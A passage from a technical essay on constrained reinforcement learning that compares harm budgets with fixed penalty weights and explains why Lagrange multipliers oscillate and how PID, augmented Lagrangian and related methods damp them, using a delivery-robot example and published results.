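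It is easier to say that a price of 2 pence is too little and 70 pence too much than to name the right price in advance, so the designer can use the test only to reject budgets whose price falls outside that range. If the designer instead keeps revising the budget until the price looks right, that is a slow way of choosing a fixed weight, and one could object that the designer should have picked the price to begin with.

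A multiplier may still be changing when training stops, so its final value may be inaccurate. The designer can check that value by training again under a slightly different budget and dividing the difference in reward by the difference in harm.

### Adding up different harms

The robot may occasionally hit someone as well as make people step aside, and a single budget requires counting both in the same units. If a collision counts as 20 people stepping aside, a budget of 2 per trip would allow a collision on one trip in ten, provided the robot caused no other harm. If it counts as 2,000, the same budget would allow a collision on one trip in a thousand. The choice of conversion rate therefore matters far more than whether the budget is 2 or 3.

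Geisslinger and colleagues show how much goes into such a unit. Their software for automated cars rates the harm of a possible collision between 0 and 1. For each road user, it first works out $\Delta v$, the change in speed on impact. This is the speed of the two parties relative to each other, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass, so a pedestrian hit by a car gets nearly all of it. The harm is then

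$$
H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}} .
$$

The constants come from American crash records. One set applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact occurs. $H$ estimates the chance of a serious injury or worse. Multiplying it by the probability of the collision gives the risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, gender and damage to property, and they decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. These choices are defensible, but a planner that uses this scale has to treat every serious injury alike. HSE puts money values on injuries by comparing them with death, but says no agreed weights exist for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person.

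A fixed weight has the same problem, since it also multiplies a single total. Separate budgets for collisions and for stepping aside would avoid the conversion, but the company would have to justify two numbers.

### Over what period, and for whom

A harm budget also needs a time period. A limit per trip lets total harm grow with the number of trips. If the company puts ten times as many robots on the same street, the people there suffer ten times the harm, even though every robot is within its limit. A yearly limit for the whole fleet prevents that, but it allows harm to bunch up in a short time. With 300 trips and 600 units a year, a robot could make all 100 of its fast trips in December. HSE dealt with bunching in its chemical limits by setting one level for the eight-hour average and another for the 15-minute average.

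A fixed weight doesn't require choosing a period over which to total the harm. It subtracts the same amount from the reward for each unit of harm, regardless of when the harm occurs or how many robots the company has. For the same reason, it doesn't limit the total harm a growing fleet can do to a street.

The budget must also say whose harm it limits. HSE's limits apply to each person, whereas the robot's 2 units per trip are a total for everybody. Suppose a stallholder on the fast route has to move a display on every fast trip, which accounts for one of the 4 units. With 100 fast trips a year, the stallholder bears 100 units while most passers-by bear one or two. To protect people separately, the designer gives person $i$ a harm cost $C_i$, a budget $d_i$ and a multiplier $\lambda_i$, and the Lagrangian becomes

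$$
\mathcal{L}=J_R(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).
$$

If the stallholder's budget is 50 units a year and the shared budget for everybody stays at 600, the robot can make only 50 fast trips. It then earns 7.5 per trip and causes 1.5 units of harm in total, which is within the shared budget, so the shared multiplier falls to zero. The stallholder's multiplier is 3, because one more unit of harm to the stallholder would allow one more fast trip, which earns 3 more than a slow one. At 10 pence per unit of reward, the company gives up 30 pence each time the stallholder can leave the display alone.

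This works for a stallholder, whom the robot can recognise by location, but for thousands of strangers the designer would have to set budgets by group or by place. The choice of group matters too. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses a version of this problem. It observes that risk-based planners usually measure risk to the automated vehicle itself, and proposes one that can switch to minimising risk from the perspective of any other road user.

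A single fixed weight, like a shared budget, doesn't account separately for harm to the stallholder. The designer can replace the single weight with a separate caring coefficient for each person, but must then find a value for each coefficient.

### Averages and bad trips

Even when the unit, the period and the list of people are specified, "no more than 2 per trip" can mean several things. Let $C$ be the harm on one trip, which varies by chance. So far, the budget has limited the average of $C$. The main alternatives restrict the trips where $C$ is high.

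A chance limit caps how often harm may exceed $d$:

$$
\Pr(C>d)\le\alpha .
$$

A limit on conditional value at risk, or CVaR, caps the average harm over the worst share $\alpha$ of trips:

$$
\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\}\le d .
$$

The best $\nu$ is the level of harm at which the worst trips begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which those trips exceed it. An almost-sure limit requires $\Pr(C\le d)=1$, so every trip must stay within $d$, except for a set of trips with probability zero.

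With only the fast and slow routes, $d=2$ and $\alpha=10\%$, these limits lead to quite different robots.

| Limit | Largest share of fast trips | Average harm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm at most 2 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 8 |
| At most 10% of trips above 2 | 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Worst 10% of trips average at most 2 | 1 in 30 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Every trip at most 2 | none | 1 | 7 |

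A limit on average harm permits very bad events if they are rare enough, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A chance limit ignores how bad the bad trips are. If the fast route caused 40 units of harm instead of 4, the chance limit would still allow it one time in ten. The average limit would allow it only one time in 39, and the CVaR limit one time in 390.

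Sootla and colleagues built Sauté RL to enforce almost-sure limits. The agent observes the fraction $z$ of its budget $d$ that remains, which starts at 1 and falls by $c_t/d$ when a step causes harm $c_t$. Once $z$ drops below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the task reward. They compared this method with agents that had a limit on average harm, including one trained with PID-Lagrangian, a version of the learned multiplier designed to be steadier. In one task, Car Goal, a simulated car has to reach a goal next to an unsafe area, and each step inside the area counts as 1 unit of harm. The comparison uses results from the training runs.

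| Agent | Task score | Average harm | 90% of runs at or below | 99% of runs at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The budget was about 20, which was the average harm done by the agent with no limit. The PID-Lagrangian agent stayed comfortably within budget on average, but about one run in a hundred reached 83 or more, roughly four times the budget, and its worst runs did more harm than the worst runs of the agent with no limit.

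The comparison is somewhat unfair to average limits, because a budget equal to the harm a careless agent causes anyway places almost no restriction on behavior. A tighter average limit would also have restricted the worst runs. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. By the same reasoning, if runs average 0.2 unsafe steps, at most 1% of them can have 20 or more.

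The table also allows a rough implied-price test. Sauté RL scored 0.1 points lower on the task than the PID-Lagrangian agent but took 13.5 fewer unsafe steps, a loss of less than 0.01 points per unsafe step avoided. The true loss may be even smaller, since the scores varied by about 0.5 around their averages. A budget of 20 fails the test badly, because nearly all the harm it allowed could have been avoided with almost no loss in score.

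In another experiment, Sootla and colleagues had agents balance a double pendulum. The agents with average limits learned to keep the safety cost low from some starting positions but allowed a high cost from others. A delivery company could accidentally do the same, meeting its average limit across the city while one neighbourhood suffers most of the harm.

Even an almost-sure limit on total harm does not control how the harm builds up during a trip. Eckel and colleagues illustrate this with two paths around a forbidden zone that have similar totals, though one stays in the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three in a row. Their measure divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run by the length of the run. They take the highest value in each batch of runs and average these values over training. In runs of 50 steps, the two paths would score 0.16 and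 0.06.

They consider long violations more harmful than occasional ones, and less useful for learning where the boundary lies. The point about learning is plausible for their task, but whether long violations do more harm depends on the kind of harm. Blocking a wheelchair user for eight seconds is probably worse than delaying eight people for a second each, but eight separate collisions are surely worse than one in which the robot stays in contact for eight seconds.

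A fixed weight on total harm has the same two faults. It can't distinguish the two paths, and it counts one trip with 4 units of harm the same as four trips with 1 unit each. A designer can fix the first fault by counting more harm for each consecutive step, in either a budget or a weighted reward. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) addresses the second by giving the agent a running total of harm and penalising only runs that exceed the limit.

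The form of the penalty determines which kind of limit it corresponds to. Jiang and colleagues prove that a penalty that ignores the size of the overrun gives an optimal policy for some chance limit. A penalty proportional to the overrun gives an optimal policy for some limit on the average overrun, and an infinite penalty rules out overruns. But the designer can't tell in advance which $\alpha$ a finite penalty corresponds to. If the robot loses a fixed amount for each trip above 2 units, it always takes the fast route when that amount is below 3 and never takes it when the amount is above 3, so a designer who wanted one fast trip in ten could not get it by choosing a penalty.

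### A limit with weights underneath

Geisslinger and colleagues use both a limit and weights in their software for automated cars. At each moment, the software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. The car may take a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only when nothing better is available. In their example, the car stays behind some cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the maximum.

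Among the acceptable paths, the car picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk part is itself a weighted sum,

$$
J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R .
$$

$J_B$ is the average risk across road users, $J_E$ measures how unequally the risk is spread among them, and $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ gives somewhat less weight to people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. If no acceptable path exists, the software ignores comfort and travel time and minimises only this risk cost.

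They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, with equal weights and without the responsibility term, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner that counted only the car's own risk. The highest risks recorded for pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower under the new planner, while the highest risks for the car were similar. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the maximum from that of the weights.

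The structure Geisslinger and colleagues propose resembles HSE's, with a limit at the top and weighing below it. It handles a limit that can't be met better than an ordinary multiplier does, because the car still has a rule to follow when every path is too risky. But it needs more numbers than either a budget or a weight alone, and they leave both the weights and the maximum to social consensus. Even the maximum involves a trade-off, since they ask how much risk society will accept "in exchange for mobility". They add that speed limits already balance risk against traffic flow.

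### Limits that give way at a price

What if the company can't say whether 2 is the right number, or whether any robot can meet it? Ding and colleagues let training adjust the limit as well as the policy. The designer supplies a starting budget $d$ and a cost $h(u)$ for relaxing it by $u$ units, and the agent solves

$$
\max_{\pi,\,u}\;J_R(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d+u .
$$

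(They write it with minimum requirements instead of a harm budget, but the idea is the same.) The budget stops moving when one more unit of relaxation would cost as much as it earns. Since the multiplier measures what it earns, this happens when

$$
h'(u)=\lambda ,
$$

where $h'(u)$ is the extra cost of relaxing a little further. An earlier paper on supervised learning, *Resilient Constrained Learning*, gives the motivation, which is that people often can't tell what a requirement will do to performance until they have solved the problem. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the same method for predictions, and describes the original limits as becoming soft constraints.

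With $h(u)=u^2$, the penalty for relaxing the budget a little further is $2u$, and the budget relaxes until this equals the multiplier. The robot's multiplier is 1 for budgets between 1 and 4 units of harm, so its budget rises from 2 to 2.5. If roadworks cut the slow route's reward from 7 to 4, the multiplier becomes 2 and the budget rises to 3. If the slow route instead earns 9.4, the budget rises only to 2.1. As with a fixed weight, people on the pavement therefore lose more protection when protecting them means giving up more reward.

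A quadratic penalty on relaxing the budget also guarantees that the original budget will be relaxed if it restricts the robot at all, because the first small relaxation adds almost no penalty and always increases the reward. Anyone who had defended the limit of 2 units as a right would object to that.

The method is most useful when the original limits are impossible to meet. Ding and colleagues tested this on a larger map of the patrol problem, where they set the minimum times for the two regions too high to meet. A method that kept the limits fixed produced a policy that never watched the third region, where the robot should spend the rest of its time. Their method lowered the minimums and produced a policy that covered all three. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds of training. This guarantee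 measures violations against the relaxed limits, so it doesn't protect people who were relying on the original ones.

Somebody still has to choose $h$, the penalty for harm above the starting budget. The simplest choice is $h(u)=wu$, a constant penalty of $w$ per unit. With $w=1.5$, the robot keeps to 2 units of harm when it carries ordinary parcels, because each extra unit earns only 1. With hot food, each extra unit earns 3, so the robot accepts the penalty and takes the fast route every time, just as it would under a fixed weight of 1.5.

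## Why the multiplier oscillates and what steadies it

A multiplier that is still oscillating when training ends spoils the implied-price test and makes the agent's behaviour depend on when training stops. The multiplier can oscillate because the agent switches abruptly between policies that are each best for a slightly different multiplier. Even if the agent changes smoothly, the multiplier can oscillate because it adjusts too late.

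### Jumping between best policies

Suppose the delivery robot finds the best route for the current multiplier before every update, and the dual step size is 0.3. On the fast route it is 2 units over its budget of 2, so the multiplier rises by 0.6. On the slow route it is 1 unit under, so the multiplier falls by 0.3. From a start at zero, the multiplier goes

$$
0,\;\;0.6,\;\;1.2,\;\;0.9,\;\;1.5,\;\;1.2,\;\;0.9,\;\dots
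$$

and from 0.9 onwards it repeats the same three values for ever. In each round of three, the robot takes the fast route once, at 0.9, and the slow route twice, at 1.5 and 1.2, so its average harm is exactly 2. But no single policy in the cycle uses exactly the whole budget.

A smaller step size narrows the multiplier's range, but the robot still jumps between routes. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier moves within a band 0.2 wide instead of 0.6. If the step size shrank slowly towards zero, the multiplier would converge to 1, the correct value, and the robot would still jump. No rule for adjusting the multiplier can fix this while the robot always commits to one route, because its harm is then either 4 or 1, never 2.

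### Why the average is right when the last policy is wrong

The average comes out right because the multiplier keeps a running total of the overrun. Each update adds $\eta$ times the current overrun, or more if the floor at zero stops the multiplier from falling. After $T$ updates from a start at zero,

$$
\lambda_T\;\ge\;\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big),
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_C(\pi_t)\;\le\; d+\frac{\lambda_T}{\eta\,T}.
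$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. The robot's multiplier never exceeds 1.5, so its total overrun never exceeds $1.5/0.3=5$ units. After 100 updates, its average harm is therefore at most 2.05.

Researchers call the policy after each update an iterate. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that the standard guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning cover the average of the iterates but not the last one, which is what people normally deploy. If the delivery company stops training at an arbitrary point in the cycle, it has a one in three chance of deploying a robot that always takes the fast route and causes twice the permitted harm. If it instead picks the best saved policy that meets the budget, the robot always takes the slow route and earns 7 instead of 8.

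To deploy the average, the company would have to keep many saved policies and choose one at random before each trip. Averaging their network weights instead wouldn't give the same behaviour, because a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its weights. For example, if one network passes pedestrians on the left and another passes them on the right, a network with the average of their weights might drive straight at them.

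Moskovitz and colleagues tried this on a problem much like the robot's. An agent had two actions and earned a reward of 1 for one of them, but the limit allowed that action at most half the time. When the agent stored its policy in a table, the latest policy kept oscillating but the average policy converged. When it used a neural network, neither the latest policy nor the one with averaged weights converged.

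Averaging can also hide the oscillation. In another test, a simulated figure had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the figure alternated between walking normally, which put it over the limit, and lying on the ground.

### A multiplier that lags behind

Most agents learn in small steps and don't leap from one best policy to another. To see what happens then, let $p$, the robot's share of fast trips, change gradually. The Lagrangian for a budget of 2 is

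$$
\mathcal{L}=7+3p-\lambda(3p-1),
$$

and its slope in $p$ is $3-3\lambda$. If the robot adjusts $p$ in proportion to that slope, at a speed $\kappa$, and the multiplier follows its usual rule, then in continuous time

$$
\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa\,(3-3\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(3p-1).
$$

Both rates are zero at the solution, $p=1/3$ and $\lambda=1$. Write $x=p-1/3$ and $y=\lambda-1$ for the distances from it. The equations become $\dot x=-3\kappa y$ and $\dot y=3\eta x$, where a dot means a rate of change. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

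$$
\ddot x+9\kappa\eta\,x=0 .
$$

This is the equation of a mass bouncing on a spring without friction. The robot and its multiplier circle the solution forever, once every $2\pi/(3\sqrt{\kappa\eta})$ units of time, without getting closer. The multiplier rises for as long as harm is above the budget, so it peaks just as harm comes back down to the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, and it pushes harm well below the budget before falling enough to let harm rise again. The multiplier therefore lags harm by a quarter of a cycle.

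A robot that starts on the fast route with a multiplier of zero can't follow a full circle at first, because $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1. It ends up in a loop where $p$ moves between 0 and 2/3 and harm swings between 1 and 3 units. Starting the multiplier at exactly 1 leads to the same loop. A step size 100 times smaller makes each swing ten times as long but doesn't change the range of harm.

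This is milder than jumping in one respect, because $p$ passes through 1/3 twice in every loop. A policy saved at either moment would use the whole budget without exceeding it, but noisy measurements of harm would make those moments hard to find.

Real training also takes steps of finite size, which can turn the circle into a widening spiral. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. If both players follow the slope, they move away from the solution at any step size.

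### Where the friction comes from

The spring is more than a figure of speech. In 1987, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the same kind of equation for any smooth problem of minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$, with a multiplier that rises at the rate $g$:

$$
\ddot x+A\,\dot x+g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\,\nabla^2 g .
$$

The matrix $A$, which combines the curvature of the objective and of the limit, acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that the swings die out and the system satisfies the limit if the system stays bounded and $A$ is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction.

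The two-route robot has no friction because its reward and harm are both straight lines in $p$. The robot with one route and an adjustable speed, which earns $4\sqrt h$ for $h$ units of harm, does have some. With a budget of 4 and $\kappa=\eta=1$, each of its swings near the solution is about two-thirds the size of the one before. Constrained decision problems resemble the two-route case, since expected reward and expected harm are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action. (Measured in the weights of a neural network, the curvature can take any form, including one that makes the swings grow.)

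Platt and Barr tried to recover a grid of ones and zeros, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. Their objective was linear, and the multipliers oscillated without damping. Adding a quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{c}{2}g^2$, stopped the oscillation for a wide range of $c$, from 0.02 to 2.

### Responding to the current overrun

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* treats the multiplier as a controller, which damps the oscillation without changing the objective. A controller adjusts an input to hold a measurement at a target, as a thermostat adjusts a heater to hold a room's temperature. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies the same idea to training in general. Its controller uses no details of how the training step works and relies only on a higher multiplier leading to less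 violation.

In these terms, the ordinary multiplier is an integral controller, because its setting depends on the total of past errors. A 90-degree lag is a familiar sign that such a controller is badly tuned. The standard cure is to respond to the current error as well. For the robot, this adds a term to the multiplier's rate of change that is proportional to the rate of change of harm, which is $3\dot p$:

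$$
\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(3p-1)+3\beta\,\frac{dp}{dt}
\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
\ddot x+9\kappa\beta\,\dot x+9\kappa\eta\,x=0 .
$$

The middle term acts as friction. It holds the multiplier back when harm is falling, which reduces overshoot. With $\kappa=\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, each swing is about 39% as large as the one before, and with $\beta=2/3$ the robot approaches the solution without oscillating. With $\beta=10$, the multiplier counteracts every change in harm so strongly that the robot takes about 7 units of time to halve its distance from the solution.

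The full rule by Stooke and colleagues has three parts, which control engineers call proportional, integral and derivative, or PID. At each update, the algorithm measures the harm $J_C$ and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta&=J_C-d,\\
I&\leftarrow\max(0,\;I+\Delta),\\
D&=\max(0,\;J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}}),\\
\lambda&=\max(0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D D).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is an earlier measurement of harm, and the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. $K_P$ plays the same role as $\beta$. The derivative term responds to rising harm even when the agent is still within its budget, and is zero when harm is falling. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier, with $K_I$ as the dual step size. The integral term is necessary because without it the weight on harm would drop to zero as soon as the overrun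 ended.

The experiments used Safety Gym robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. In one task for the four-legged robot, harm swung widely under the ordinary rule with $K_I=0.01$. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at every limit tested (50, 100, 150 and 200 per run) while reward stayed good. Across four tasks, two proportional gains reduced the total harm above the limit during training at every useful $K_I$ below 0.1.

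A designer can also suppress the swings in harm by making the ordinary multiplier update very quickly. With $K_I=0.1$, harm in the same task stayed steady, but the weight on harm jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the agent earned less reward. With a proportional term and $K_I=0.001$, the weight held fairly steady and the agent could keep improving at the task. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

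The gains, like a fixed weight, depend on the units of reward. If the robot's rewards were ten times as large, the same gains would act as if they were a tenth as large. Stooke and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the harm part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. In a navigation task, learning then looked almost the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

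### The same friction as a squared penalty

The proportional term and Platt and Barr's quadratic penalty look like different remedies, but they are closely related. Adding the penalty to a budget that binds gives what is known as the augmented Lagrangian,

$$
\mathcal{L}_c(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)-\frac c2\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)^2 .
$$

A small change in the policy changes this objective by the change in reward minus $(\lambda+c\,(J_C-d))$ times the change in harm. The effective weight on harm is therefore the multiplier plus a constant times the current overrun. Proportional and integral control together produce the same form of weight.

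Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, made the connection exact. When a quantity must equal a given value, the two methods produce the same sequence of models, provided that $c$ equals the strength of the proportional correction and the starting values match. When a quantity must stay at or below a limit, as with a harm budget, the sequences can differ, but under standard conditions both methods have the same stable end points and converge quickly once they get close to one.

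This is why damping worked on the cosine problem, where the learner minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. At the solution, $x=\pi/6$, the ordinary Lagrangian has a curvature of about −1.15, so the solution is a local maximum in $x$ and the learner moves away from it. The squared penalty adds $c\cos^2 x=0.75c$ to the curvature. Once $c$ exceeds about 1.54, the solution becomes a local minimum and the learner can settle there.

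A designer can't work out that threshold without knowing the solution. Setting $c$ very high to be safe slows training, as a $\beta$ of 10 did for the robot. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using existing augmented Lagrangian schedules, which raise $c$ during training when violations don't shrink fast enough.

The equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. If it takes several, the proportional correction stays at its old value, and from the second step on the agent maximises the ordinary Lagrangian again. The PID experiments made eight passes over each batch of data between multiplier updates, so the theory only roughly explains their success.

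A robot that retrains fully before every update is the extreme case, and there a proportional term cannot stop the jumping. For training of this kind, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian, with the penalty recalculated as the policy changes. For the robot, the penalty makes mixing the routes better than always taking either one. The best share of fast trips satisfies

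$$
3p-1=\frac{1-\lambda}{c}
$$

whenever that gives a $p$ between 0 and 1. The table compares this with the ordinary rule, with $c=\eta=0.3$.

| Update | Ordinary rule: multiplier, harm | Squared penalty: multiplier, harm |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 1 | 0.6, 4 | 0.6, 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.9, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 1.2, 1 | 1, 2 |

After two updates the robot takes the fast route one time in three and keeps to that rate. The squared penalty therefore deals with jumping as well as delay. It complicates reinforcement learning, though, because the square of average harm can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards for each step, so the learner has to keep re-estimating its average harm while it trains.

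The right strength also depends on how sharply harm responds to the policy. If a small change in the network's weights alters harm a great deal, a strong correction overshoots, and if harm hardly responds, a weak correction takes too long. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, therefore divide the correction by the squared steepness of the harm constraint. Their effective weight on harm is

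$$
\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_C-d)}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert^2+\epsilon},
$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the overrun to remove in one step and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The robot's harm changes by 3 for each unit of $p$. Leaving reward and the multiplier aside, a full correction from $p=1$ would lower $p$ by $2/3$ and land exactly on the budget. The extra term vanishes within the budget, so it speeds up the return to safety without changing which policies solve the problem.

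### Damping both players

ReLOAD, the method that gives the paper by Moskovitz and colleagues its title, uses an optimistic update. This takes the latest measurement, doubles it and subtracts the one before, as a guess at where things are heading:

$$
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,[\,2J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})-d\,]\big).
$$

The bracket equals the current overrun plus the latest change in harm, so the multiplier gets a proportional correction of strength $\eta$. ReLOAD applies the same adjustment to the estimates of reward and harm that guide the policy, which requires keeping a copy of the previous value network.

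Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one of the two players does not always lead to convergence. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that correcting only the multiplier does lead to convergence for a class of problems with equality requirements. The robot example shows how both results can hold. If the policy and the multiplier update at the same time, each using the other's old value, a correction of strength $\eta$ on the multiplier alone roughly cancels the outward spiral and leaves the robot circling. If the multiplier updates first and the policy responds to its new value, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien assume, any small correction makes the circles shrink.

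With both players corrected, Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate of both the policy and the multiplier converges, as long as the learner works directly with the shares of time the agent spends on each action. The robot would therefore settle on taking the fast route one time in three, even though many other policies score equally well at a multiplier of 1. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but the experiments are encouraging. The walking figure learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it under the height limit. In a ball-catching game, the limit allowed about one trip per game to the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring the balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it waited on the right until the last moment and then went across.

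### Moving the target

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC. It groups everything that upsets the system, such as noisy measurements and the agent's own changes of policy, into a single disturbance. An observer estimates that disturbance from recent changes in harm, and the multiplier offsets it. The method also replaces the budget with a moving target $r$, which starts at the agent's current level of harm and descends smoothly to $d$. Combining the two gives

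$$
\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)(J_C-r)+(k_d+\omega)(\dot J_C-\dot r)+\omega k_p\!\int(J_C-r)\,dt-\ddot r ,
$$

where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are gains and $\omega$ sets how quickly the observer adapts.

If $r$ equals $d$, this is a PID rule with linked gains. ADRC's additions are therefore the moving target and a way of choosing $\omega$ from the harm observed so far. For the delivery robot, the target would start at 4 and, with a tightening speed of 0.1 per update, fall to about 3.5 after ten updates and 2.2 after forty. The method allows some early overrun so that the multiplier doesn't build up and overshoot.

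In a simulated racing-car task, agents trained with the algorithm PPO broke their limit during 81% of training under the ordinary multiplier, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. The size of the gain depends on the algorithm. With two algorithms that reuse old data, the rates under all three rules were within about four percentage points of each other on the same task, though ADRC helped both algorithms more in an object-pushing task.

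When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target from the PPO version, violations rose from 33% to 65% in that set of runs, so the target accounts for much of the method's effect. Their results only partly support their claim that the method frees users from hand-tuning. Changing $k_p$ from 1 to 0.01 cut violations from 70% to 20%, though every value they tried beat PID, which had 79%.

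### A multiplier for every place

A single multiplier puts the same weight on harm everywhere. If the designer sets a limit on harm for every state, each state needs its own multiplier, and a neural network has to supply them. The delivery robot might then put a high weight on harm outside a school and a low one on an empty street.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why a multiplier network makes the swings worse. The network generalises, so a weight that overshoots outside the school also rises on the safe streets nearby. Later training may also erase the weight that kept the robot away from the school, because the robot gathers no more data there once it has learned to avoid it.

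The remedy by Zhang, Yang and colleagues combines a squared penalty with a different way of training the network. For each state $s$, the algorithm calculates what the multiplier should become,

$$
\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big(0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho\,F(s)\big),
$$

and trains the network to match these values, as in an ordinary prediction task. $F(s)$ measures how far the policy exceeds the limit from state $s$ onwards, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, which rises towards a ceiling while violations remain large. They report steadier training than earlier methods, with better safety and reward.

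They also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the network can represent any function and that reward and harm curve in the directions the proof needs as the policy changes. In the practical version, $F$ is the expected discounted number of future unsafe steps. This is never negative, so apart from estimation errors the targets can rise but never fall. That may be acceptable when the aim is no harm, but under a budget that allows some harm, a street that was dangerous only because the robot used to drive badly would keep its high weight.

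### When no policy can meet the budget

All these methods assume that there is a solution to settle on. If no policy meets the budget, the multiplier's endless climb gradually changes how the agent behaves. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the policy's steps from growing too large. Written that way, the agent maximises

$$
\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,J_R(\pi)-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,J_C(\pi).
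$$

At a multiplier of 9, the task reward has a weight of 10%, and at 99, 1%. In the limit, the agent only minimises harm, which for most tasks means doing as little as possible.

Suppose the robot can stay in the depot for no reward, but its parking place partly blocks a doorway, which counts as 0.6 units of harm per refused order. Even parking then exceeds a budget of 0.5. With a dual step size of 0.1, the robot switches from the fast route to the slow one and keeps using it until the multiplier reaches 17.5, after about 330 updates in total. It then parks. Because it is still 0.1 over budget, the multiplier keeps rising, and the robot never makes another delivery.

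A budget that is temporarily impossible to meet can keep the multiplier high long after the problem is fixed, an effect control engineers call windup. Suppose the budget is 2, the depot is harmless, and a faulty sensor records 10 units of harm per trip for 50 updates, whatever the robot does. A multiplier that started at 1 climbs to 41. After the sensor is repaired, the robot stays in the depot until the multiplier falls below 7, which takes 170 updates at 0.2 per update.

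Platt and Barr illustrated the underlying problem with a system constrained to make $x$ equal to both 0 and 1. The system settles on a compromise while the multipliers grow without bound, so they suggested capping the multipliers at some large value. A cap of 10 would shorten the robot's wait after the sensor fault to 15 updates. But a cap can also prevent the robot from meeting a feasible budget. With a harmless depot and a budget of 0.5, a cap of 5 would leave the robot on the slow route at twice the permitted harm, because it refuses orders only once the weight reaches 7.

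The multiplier's path helps the designer tell the two problems apart. Under the ordinary rule, a multiplier that swings around a steady level means average harm is on budget, even if the current policy isn't. If the multiplier keeps climbing, its average rise per update divided by the dual step size gives the average overrun. A long climb can mean that the budget is too tight to meet, but it can also mean that the step size is too small for the scale of the rewards. Before loosening the budget, the designer could train the agent only to minimize harm and see how low harm can go.

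## How much harm is done while the agent learns

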